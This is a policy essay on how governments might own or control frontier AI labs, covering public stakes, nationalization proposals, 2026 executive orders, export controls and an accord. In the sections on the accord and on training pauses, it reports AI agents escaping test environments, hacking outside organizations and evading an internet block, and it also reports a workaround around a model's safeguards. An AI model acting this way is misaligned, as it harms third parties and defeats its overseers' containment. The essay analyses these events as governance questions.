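Altman first suggested a public stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that he had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, he wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join. The same month, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House.

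The stake was meant to provide income. The published accounts don't include a board seat for the government or make clear whether the shares would have votes. Even with votes, a 5 percent stake would give the government little influence, because OpenAI's foundation appoints the board. The income would also be small. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, so a 5 percent yearly payout would be about $6 per American. Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that investors thought the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favor with the administration. OpenAI had some reason to want that favor, because officials were then deciding when it could release its most powerful models widely.

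President Trump also described a public stake mainly as a way to share the money. He said in June that Americans could become partners in AI companies and would like AI better as a result (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He doesn't appear to have said whether the stake should carry voting rights.

Trump's administration has taken both kinds of stake elsewhere, with a veto at U.S. Steel and very little formal power at Intel. It has also influenced companies without using shares. Trump publicly called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before announcing the government's investment. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*, although the government owned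 no stake in Nvidia. A president can therefore have much more power over who leads a company than the government's votes give him.

### Nationalizing labs that markets reject

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose complete public ownership, but only if the labs fail as businesses. They argue that leading models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free models that are nearly as good. Investors might therefore abandon the labs even though millions of people find their products useful.

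The government would then divide each lab in two. A public agency similar to a national laboratory would develop the models, with oversight from Congress. Local or regional utilities would run the data centers, much as some cities run their own water systems. There would be no outside shareholders, so voting rights would no longer be an issue. Schneier and Sanders want the government to control the labs in the public interest and to offer open models without advertising. They also want the agencies to pursue usefulness rather than AGI, which would take the two labs out of the AGI race.

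The senator's bill forbids the public fund from rescuing an AI company, whereas Schneier and Sanders want the government to buy a lab when it fails. Waiting for a collapse would lower the price, but the government would be buying the labs just when their staff had the most reason to leave. Schneier and Sanders would also cut the highest salaries to civil service levels, and they say that employees who object can go elsewhere. If the best researchers did, the government would own the labs but have no one who knew how to run them.

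Investors and customers had not abandoned either lab by late 2026. In June, Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, and in September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

### A regulator with money at stake

A government that owns shares in a lab would profit from releases it is supposed to judge. According to The Financial Express, Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argues that officials would focus on making the investment pay off instead of protecting the public. DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's March valuation by 10 percent, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, and a 50 percent stake almost $43 billion.

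The government already has a financial interest in AI companies' profits, because it collects 21 cents in tax from each dollar of taxable corporate profit. A 5 percent stake would add to this conflict of interest by entitling it to about 4 cents of the remaining 79. A stake in OpenAI alone would also give the government a reason to favor OpenAI over its competitors. If a delayed OpenAI model sent customers to Anthropic, the Treasury could collect tax from Anthropic instead, but the stake would lose value. Altman's suggestion that every lab contribute would fix much of this favoritism, though the government would still be tempted to approve every lab's models.

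Having different people manage the shares and review the models could help, as could nonvoting shares, which would involve the managers less in the lab's decisions. Senator Sanders's bill goes further than the other proposals here because it lets the fund's directors sacrifice profit for public safety. It also bans commissioners from owning AI shares, makes them publish their votes and stops them from working for an AI company for five years after they leave.

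These rules would restrain the commissioners but not the voters. If every family expected a few thousand dollars a year from AI, a politician who wanted to pause training would have to explain why the checks were shrinking. Gains on the government's shares might also influence the president. Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had already earned $60 billion, according to TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. A president who boasts about such gains would probably not be eager to order a recall.

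Public shares would also weaken Bostrom's two vetoes. He wants the company and the government to check each other, which they will do less often if both profit from the same release.

### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, worries instead that public ownership would speed up a merging of corporate and government power that is already under way. He thinks officials could use a centrally controlled AI to watch citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behavior. He expects them to use it against conservatives, and warns that America could beat China and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

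This is a serious objection to the senator's bill and an even more serious one to nationalization. The bill does limit each party to four commissioners and forbid the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies, so the commission couldn't legally turn the labs into one central AI. But a president who got around those limits would have influence over half the shares in every large AI company.

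The objection is much weaker against a small stake without votes. Rejecting public ownership would not prevent what Sacks fears, because the government doesn't need shares to pressure a lab, as Nvidia and the June shutdown of two leading models suggest. It would leave the chief executives in charge, and Senator Sanders argues that fewer than a dozen of them should not decide humanity's future with no democratic input. Sacks accepts that Sanders's idea appeals to many people, including conservatives. He blames AI executives for frightening the public, and said he could almost support the bill as a "stupidity tax" on them.

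### Where the bill and the talks stood in late 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor and no later action. Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities may be more receptive to it, but he had no cosponsors in June, and Trump could veto the bill.

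The talks had not produced a deal with any lab. When TIME asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He flatly rejected nationalizing the labs in the same interview. By December 1, attention had moved to Nvidia. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that Trump had discussed a stake with White House officials but not with the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia didn't need government help, and Trump worried about accusations of insider trading.

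The government would probably need a new law to take a stake in the labs. Congress had already provided the money for the Intel deal through a 2022 law on chip factories, but no similar program exists for labs. The administration has nonetheless taken stakes in 41 companies, and DeHaven says it did so without congressional approval. He expects the Democrats who take over Congress in 2027 to investigate these stakes.

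## Federal control built up measure by measure while labs stay private

The government can also gain control over the labs without owning any part of them. In their 2024 essay "Soft Nationalization", Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predict that Washington will do this through many separate measures, adding more as its worries about national security grow. The companies would stay private throughout. Cheng and Katzke offer this as a forecast and don't endorse any of the measures. (Katzke later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*.)

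They wrote partly in response to Aschenbrenner, whose merged project they consider possible but not the most likely outcome. They expect officials to fear that a takeover would slow the labs down and that the US would lose its lead over China. Some frontier research happens inside companies such as Google, where it is so closely tied to the rest of the business that separating it would start a huge legal and political fight. The government probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as keeping the best models away from rivals, and it can get that control for much less than the price of a lab.

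### Thirteen sets of levers

Cheng and Katzke list 13 sets of "policy levers" and sort them into four groups. Most of the sets range from ordinary regulation to something close to ownership.

| Group | What it covers | A mild lever | A strong lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Oversight, leadership, joint projects | A government liaison works inside the lab | Officials appoint key executives |
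| Operations | Training, customers, deployment, compute | The lab reports its large training runs | The government bans training above a set size |
| Security | Staff, research secrets, cybersecurity, containment | Key researchers need security clearances | The government assigns researchers to projects |
| Finance | Shares, profits, taxes | The government buys a minority stake | The government buys the whole company |

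These measures can build on one another. A liaison might report that a lab's next model is unusually good at breaking into networks. Officials might then make the lab check who its customers are, later require approval for large customers, and finally let the lab sell only through a federal agency. The government would then decide who could use the model without having bought anything.

Three scenarios illustrate how federal control might grow while the labs stay private. In the first, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. Washington restricts where key researchers may travel and work, and puts liaisons in the labs to identify them. In the second, set in 2029, intelligence agencies learn that China is developing drone swarms that fight without human help. The government makes the labs do military work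 and puts its own representatives on their boards. In the third, set in 2035, a biotech start-up discovers that its AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular people, so the government buys the company and bans similar private research.

Cheng and Katzke label the first scenario "low" government control, which seems odd, since a ban on taking a foreign job would be drastic for the researchers affected. The third scenario is a strong intervention, because the government ends up owning the start-up, but this is only one company with one dangerous technique, and the rest of the industry stays private.

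### If the government became very alarmed

One reader of the essay doubted its reasons for expecting Washington to stop short of full nationalization. The reader suspected that if officials became alarmed enough about superintelligence, they would get around the legal and economic obstacles and fully nationalize the labs, or do something practically indistinguishable from it.

Cheng and Katzke replied that a government could control the uses of AI that affect national security while owning little or nothing. They also expect politicians to take years to become as worried as AI researchers, and to try smaller measures in the meantime. The two positions are fairly compatible, since the reader described where control might end up and the reply was mostly about how it would get there. But the reader's point is hard to dismiss, because a lab whose training runs, customers and executives all need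 federal approval is private in the sense that its shareholders still get the profits.

Another reader thought that contracts and some forms of oversight were too mild to count as nationalization of any kind, and Cheng and Katzke agreed. If every contract counts as nationalization, almost anything the federal government does will confirm the forecast. A more informative test of each measure is whether a lab can refuse it and what consequences the lab would face for refusing.

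### The June order and its voluntary review

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models. He had withdrawn an earlier draft on May 21, reportedly because he worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with China. That draft would have asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The signed order reduced the maximum to 30 days.

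The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has agencies develop a classified test of a model's skill at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are skilled enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may let officials help choose those partners. Officials could have the model for much longer than 30 days before the public gets it, because the release to partners comes first.

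The order requires agencies to build this process, but developers can decline every part of it. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could design viruses or take over AI research might not qualify for review. Senator Warren called the arrangement a "free pass" for AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Arnold & Porter point out that Trump didn't say what happens to developers that don't take part, which could leave agencies room to develop incentives.

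Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. It was still unpublished on September 9, when a coalition asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what developers were agreeing to by taking part.

Under a clause in Trump's order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only that section, so officials keep any licensing powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

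### Two releases in June

On June 12, the department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's noncitizen employees (Fortune, 2026). A company with a worldwide public product can't easily sort its users by citizenship, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. This was the 18-day shutdown that Rasser complained about.

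Rasser saw no technical reason for the shutdown. The officials' reason was that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a way around its safeguards that gave access to the stronger model's hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

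Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it. Suing would have been difficult because the main export control law, from 2018, exempts such decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. That would have left Anthropic mostly with constitutional arguments.

The Commerce Department also decided who could use Anthropic's best models while the restrictions lasted. On June 26, it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. Four days later, it dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

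As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relays a report that officials would approve customers case by case. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

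OpenAI and the White House described the delay differently. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, and that Altman spoke of a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries, during which OpenAI made changes. In a statement in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies," citing the June 2 order as proof.

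The official appears to have been right about formal authority, because no published order required OpenAI to wait. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model without approval, according to Tom's Hardware, and his department had taken a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier. OpenAI could refuse, but it had good reason to think that refusing would harm it more than a short delay.

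Officials' real authority came from the harm they could do to OpenAI. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, real authority comes from better information, but OpenAI knew more about GPT-5.6 than officials did. OpenAI objected mainly to the precedent. It didn't want this kind of process to "become the long-term default", DW reports.

### What the military may do with a model

Deployment also includes how customers use a model after the lab supplies it. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over this in early 2026. Under a contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic let the military use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth wanted the military to be free to use them for any lawful purpose.

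In February, Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened to either declare the company a supply chain risk, which would restrict defense contractors' use of Claude, or use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it supply the model on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

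Anthropic refused to drop its limits. On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth did not carry out the DPA threat, so no court had to consider whether the act can force a company to change a product as well as sell it. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

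Neither side gained final say over the other. Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon had to get its AI elsewhere. The dispute showed that a lab with a strong enough objection can refuse the US military, at least when the military has other suppliers. The Pentagon's threat would be harder to resist if only one lab had a model good enough for the job.

To prevent a repeat, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. They must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change such a system without the government's approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military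 hands* calls this the memorandum's most striking provision, because it means a lab can't withdraw a deployed model from the military on its own.

A contract alone might not achieve this, because if an agency reaches a model over the internet, the lab can cut the connection and argue about it in court afterwards. Running a copy of the weights on the government's own machines is safer, as the nuclear weapons laboratories do with OpenAI's models. The memorandum therefore gives agencies a reason to ask for copies.

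The rule concerns what a company is able to do, not what its contract allows. A contract could still forbid mass surveillance, but the lab could not switch off the model to enforce the ban. It would have to sue, and it might never learn of a violation on a classified network. It is also unclear whether training a model to refuse certain requests counts as preventing its use.

Trump backed the rule with a penalty. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end their contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts where the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one to the White House. The memorandum names no company, though this passage brings Anthropic to mind.

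NSPM-11 binds the agencies and affects a lab only if it wants to sell to them. A leading lab might be able to bear the direct loss, since the disputed contract was worth at most $200 million. The indirect loss could be larger, because other defense contractors would have to keep the lab's models out of some of their Pentagon work.

The memorandum also directs agencies to help "willing" companies guard against theft by sharing intelligence, vetting staff and protecting data centers. Labs can refuse this help, unlike in Aschenbrenner's plan. Trump also asked for a plan to give the agencies enough computing power, including new high-security facilities if Congress pays for them. This is the only one of the 2026 measures that might give the government much more computing power.

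### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses the term to cover ordinary AI.) According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies promised four layers of checks. They will monitor their models during training and deployment, particularly for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities. A separate internal team will check that the monitoring works, and then an outside auditor will do the same. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

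If a lab's agents break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, monitoring should catch them, the internal team should find out why the barrier failed, and the auditor should test the repair. The board committee would hear about all of it. But nothing in this process lets a federal official stop the test or requires the lab to wait for one. The accord doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, so each company can hire its own auditor and help write the standards it will meet.

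Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could refuse to sign, and one that signed could probably break its promise legally. But the Federal Trade Commission has sued companies for breaking public promises about privacy, arguing that they deceived their customers, and it could try the same argument with a promise about safety.

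Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. It has 120 days to deliver a report, until about the start of February 2027. Clayton's job as intelligence director gives him access to what American spies learn about attempts to steal models, but not authority over the companies that build them. Other agencies would have to act on his recommendations.

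One of those agencies, the Justice Department, announced its own task force on November 5 to serve as its main point of contact with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the new group's duties, which include coordinating investigations and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors can compel a lab to hand over documents and can charge it with crimes, so a lab can't refuse to deal with them. But prosecutors have to show that someone broke an existing law, and they usually act after the damage is done.

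In the June order, Trump had also told the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. He presumably meant criminals, but a lab whose agents attack another company might have to explain why the order doesn't apply to it. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, which would be hard to prove against a lab that wanted its agents to stay in a sealed test.

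### The pauses the labs chose

The government's measures in 2026 mostly concerned the release and use of AI models, while the labs themselves made the big decisions to pause training. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to deploy, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, wrote on August 31 that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

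OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run and announced that it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tools, such as browsers or code. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, Reuters reported.

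No official is known to have ordered any of these pauses, which is good evidence that the labs still have both formal and real authority over training. The labs noticed most of the problems first, and they decided how serious the problems were and when it would be safe to resume. The pauses are weaker evidence that the labs can be trusted with that authority. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face attack until July 20, four days after the victim disclosed it, and by August the company was under considerable pressure to show that it had reacted. A lab that kept a similar incident secret would have been under less pressure to pause.

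Officials may have more power over training than they have used. The June export ban extended to Anthropic's noncitizen employees. If the Commerce Department imposed a similar ban on a model still in training, many of the lab's researchers would have to stop working on it. At the lab that Harris and Harris describe, where well over half of the researchers were born abroad, the training run might have to stop too. Nobody has tried this, and a court might scrutinize an export control more closely if the company had no immediate plans to export the model.

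### The five control questions in late 2026

| Control question | Who has the formal right | Who seems to decide in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the compute? | The labs, their landlords and cloud companies | The same companies. New government facilities depend on money from Congress. |
| Who starts and stops training? | The lab | The lab, as the pauses of August and September suggest |
| Who holds the weights? | The lab, with some copies on government machines | Mostly the lab. NSPM-11 encourages agencies to get copies that the lab can't switch off. |
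| Who decides on deployment? | The lab, unless the Commerce Department imposes a license requirement | The lab and the administration together for the most capable models. For military use, either side can refuse a deal. |
| Who appoints and removes the leaders? | The lab's board, or whoever elects it | The same people, though a president can apply pressure. The accord adds a board committee that the company sets up itself. |

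In 2026 the government gained much power only over deployment, mainly through the threat of blocking releases. Stopping one release was enough to make another company ask the government before its next one. The government therefore has the least say over the earliest decision, which a lab makes before release. If a new model is dangerous to run even inside the lab, for example because it can escape, a right to delay the public launch comes too late.

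### How the forecast has held up

Cheng and Katzke correctly predicted that the government would act through separate agencies with separate powers, usually for national security reasons, and that every lab would stay private. They also predicted that Washington would not slow AI development unless it had an agreement with rivals such as China, and so far the administration has delayed releases but has not restricted training. However, officials reacted mostly to what American models could do to computer networks, and less to the triggers in Cheng and Katzke's scenarios, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a loss of researchers.

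The evidence is weaker for their claim that control will grow progressively. The export ban, the strongest measure of the year, lasted 18 days. The government never carried out its DPA threat, and later measures required less of the labs than the ban had. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce. So far federal control has looked more like a temporary emergency response than a steady buildup.

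Still, labs that have experienced government intervention may behave differently afterwards. If they now show officials each new model and wait for a favorable response, the government will have gained a say over deployment that isn't written down in any order. That could suit both sides, since the administration can deny that it licenses models and the labs avoid a fight. It suits everyone else less well, because an objection made informally, such as by phone, can't be appealed. A company that receives a formal refusal can publish it and perhaps challenge it, and Congress can ask the official who signed it for reasons.

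The objection that a truly alarmed government would take full control of the labs remains untested. Trump has flatly rejected nationalizing them. Officials were worried enough in June to shut down two models, but they were worried about hacking, and their alarm faded once Anthropic made some security commitments. Alarm about a model that its makers couldn't control would be harder to resolve.

A new administration could also reverse much of this quickly. The June order, NSPM-11, the accord and both task forces came from the executive branch, so a later president could drop them all without asking Congress. The power the Commerce Department used on June 12 would remain, because it rests on a statute.

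## Who would have the last word under each design

The table compares the designs on the five control questions. "Stated" means the people who proposed a design gave the answer. "Implied" means the answer follows from the rest of the design or from rights that companies already have. "Absent" means there is no clear answer.

| Design | Who owns the compute? | Who starts and stops training? | Who holds the weights? | Who decides on deployment? | Who appoints and removes the leaders? |
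|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 commission's program | Companies (implied) | The labs (implied) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Aschenbrenner's merged labs | Absent | A government chain of command (implied) | The companies, perhaps with the government (implied) | The government for military uses, companies later for civilian ones (stated) | The Senate confirms key officials (stated). Removal is absent. |
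| Harris and Harris's national project | Absent | Several leaders together (stated) | Absent | Project leaders (implied) | Absent |
| *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* | Absent | A board approves. Staff and the president can halt (stated). | Absent | The board inside the project, policy officials for strategic uses (stated) | The president and Senate appoint the board (implied). Removal is absent. |
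| Forethought's consortium | The consortium (implied) | The United States, by simple majority (implied) | The consortium, with a split key (stated) | Two-thirds of the votes (stated) | The United States, by simple majority (implied) |
| Stargate | Developers and Oracle (stated) | OpenAI (implied) | OpenAI (implied) | OpenAI (implied) | OpenAI's board (implied) |
| The Genesis Mission, for its own models | The government and contributing companies (stated) | Project teams (implied) | Depends on each agreement (stated) | The Energy Department, on its platform (stated) | The energy secretary may choose a director (stated) |
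| Bostrom's open investment model | The company (implied) | The company, though the government can halt it (stated) | The company, perhaps in several countries (stated) | The company, though the government can block it (stated) | Shareholders (implied) |
| Senator Sanders's 50 percent stake | Companies that the public half owns (stated) | The company's board (implied) | The company (implied) | The company's board (implied) | Shareholders, with half the votes public (stated) |
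| A 5 percent public stake | The labs or their landlords (implied) | The lab (implied) | The lab (implied) | The lab (implied) | The lab's board (implied) |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders's public labs | Local or regional utilities (stated) | A public agency (implied) | The agency, or anyone if the model is open (implied) | The agency (implied) | Absent |
| The federal measures of 2026 | Labs and cloud companies (implied) | The lab (implied) | The lab, with some government copies (implied) | The lab, unless the Commerce Department requires a license (stated) | The lab's board (implied) |

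The first four rows, all national projects, contain nine of the ten cells marked simply "absent". The private designs look more complete mainly because company law and existing contracts already settle who owns what. A government that took over the labs would have to replace those arrangements with its own. The designs that would shift the most power are therefore often the vaguest about who would end up with it.

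### The three-month delay

Applying every design to the same hard decision helps show what would happen in a dispute, which a table can't do. Aschenbrenner describes such a decision in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. In his scenario, some tests of whether an AI does what its makers intend have given ambiguous results, and there are signs that the next generation might go wrong. Someone proposes delaying the next training run by three months to gain more confidence. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model weights and is racing ahead.

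The theft gives the United States reasons both to train the next model right away and to wait. China could run the stolen model immediately, so waiting might cost the United States its lead. Lab researchers also told Harris and Harris that some individual insights about training methods could make a rival ten times more efficient, so anything else the spies took might matter as much as the weights. But if the Americans train the next model in the same insecure building, China may steal that one too, including any flaws it has.

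Under Stargate, a 5 percent public stake, the federal measures of 2026 or the commission's program, the lab decides whether to delay. Its chief executive can order the delay, and its board can overrule him. If officials want to wait and the lab doesn't, they have to improvise, perhaps by using export controls to keep foreign researchers away from the model. If the lab wants to wait and officials don't, officials can withhold money or scarce equipment, but they have no clear way to make the lab start. The delay would bind only that lab, so its American competitors could carry on.

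The lab might even decide without knowing about the theft. Harris and Harris wrote in 2025 that the labs weren't getting regular threat reports from the intelligence agencies, and that the government didn't clearly understand what the labs' best models could do. In this case, the lab would have the test results while the government had the news from China. Harris and Harris want officials to brief the labs regularly and declassify useful warnings quickly.

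Under the Genesis Mission, the answer differs only for models that teams train on government computers. The Energy Department could delay a training run by withholding its supercomputers, but a company that held the model's weights could move the work to its own computers.

In Aschenbrenner's merged project, the head of the chain of command could order the delay, and presumably only a more senior official could reverse that order. The companies could argue, but he doesn't mention giving them a vote. He isn't confident that a government project would handle such choices competently. The decision would at least apply nationwide, because the project would include every leading lab. He thinks America may need to "spend some of our lead" on safety, which separate labs could do only by coordinating.

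Suppose that three leaders vote on the run in Harris and Harris's project, one each for strategy, security and control of the AI. The control official sees the ambiguous results and votes to wait, while the strategy official sees China catching up and votes to train. If all three must approve, the control official can impose the delay alone. If two are enough, the security official casts the deciding vote and could vote either way, since the theft is a reason both to hurry and to fix the leak first. Harris and Harris don't specify how many must approve, so their design doesn't settle who would have the last word. The labs would build the model, but the proposal doesn't give them a vote either.

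*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* requires the board's approval before a large run can begin. Ambiguous results probably wouldn't persuade the required supermajority, so the run would wait without anyone ordering a delay. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president order a halt but not a start.

She also wants a separate team to estimate the chance of each possible disaster before the vote. The division that tracks China would also matter to the vote. She points out that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress.

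But the theft would make a long pause harder to manage. If the project had to stop for some time, Hastings-Woodhouse would have the United States tell China, ideally with evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. She also wants a plan for crisis diplomacy with the thief if weights are stolen. Aschenbrenner's example would require both plans at once. The evidence might persuade China to stop too, or China might see the pause as a chance to advance for three months while the United States stood still.

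In Forethought's consortium, the United States could order the delay or cancel it by simple majority, unless the safety policy forbade training after ambiguous results. Changing that policy would take two-thirds of the votes. Allies who still objected could use their kill switches. If the lab refused to start the run, the United States would need the support of at least five other founders to hire a replacement, under the rule in the note's main text. Any four founders could therefore block the replacement.

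In Bostrom's model, the company and the government can each impose the delay, and neither can overrule the other, so any disagreement means waiting. The government might be tempted to end the deadlock by breaking its promise not to seize the company.

Under Senator Sanders's bill, the dispute would take place within the company's board, where the public's directors could put safety first. If they held half the seats and everyone else opposed them, a motion to delay would fail on a tie and the run would probably go ahead. In the public labs that Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose, the agency would decide, under congressional oversight. Employees could object or resign, but there would be no private lab to disagree with the agency.

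### When the lab refuses a government use

Suppose instead that the model is finished and the military wants it to run a weapon that picks its own targets. The lab refuses.

A lab that works under contract can refuse a government demand and lose the business, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, though refusing is much less effective once the military has its own copy of the weights. The company in Bostrom's proposal could also refuse, and the government would have promised not to nationalize it in response. Under Senator Sanders's bill, the board would decide, and some of its members would get their seats through a commission that the president isn't supposed to control.

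Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, the merged companies would have little ground to refuse a military use, because he reserves those for the government. But their employees could threaten to leave, and the government would have no rival lab to turn to. In Harris and Harris's version, the project leaders would presumably decide.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the board could object only on technical grounds. Hastings-Woodhouse uses a forecasting model to illustrate the difficulty. The board could test whether the model's predictions were misleading, but other officials would have to judge how adversaries might react to them. With the weapon, the board might ask whether the model identifies targets reliably, but not whether anyone should build the weapon.

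In Forethought's consortium, the lab's refusal would matter little because the project owns the model. Allies would have more power to block deployment, since the US government can't deploy a model with its own votes alone.

### How much the right to decide is worth

The test case so far assumes that whoever has the right to decide actually does. Aghion and Tirole give reasons to doubt this, and their model can show roughly how much formal authority is worth.

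In the model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of at least three projects, or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates. Here, the boss is the government, the subordinate is a lab, and the projects are different plans for the next training run, some of which include a delay. The government learns everything about the options with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The lab does the same with probability e.

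If the government is informed, it picks its own favorite, whatever the lab recommends. There is a probability of (1−E)e that only the lab is informed, in which case the government accepts the lab's favorite. There is a probability of (1−E)(1−e) that neither is informed, and then nothing happens. The formulas are Aghion and Tirole's, but the numbers in the table are illustrations.

| Government informed (E) | Lab informed (e) | Government's choice | Lab's choice | Nothing is done | Both are informed |
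|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The last column shows how often formal authority could make a difference. If the lab had the right to decide, it would take the government's advice whenever it knew nothing itself, just as the government takes the lab's. Who has that right therefore affects the outcome only when both sides are informed and want different things. This happens in at most 9 decisions in 100 in the first row, and at most 45 in the second, where the government is better informed. Nationalizing a lab without learning more about its work would therefore change few decisions, at least while the researchers stayed and worked as hard as before.

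These results depend on strong assumptions. Each side learns either everything or nothing, independently of the other. Each side also has at least one option so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly. Finally, the lab's favorite option is good for the government on average, which is why an uninformed government accepts it.

That last assumption is the most doubtful for AGI, because the lab's preferred option might be disastrous. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole say that an uninformed boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that it isn't one of the harmful options. Hastings-Woodhouse's board does much the same when it demands evidence of safety. But this works only if the boss can check the evidence, and the test results in Aschenbrenner's example are ambiguous.

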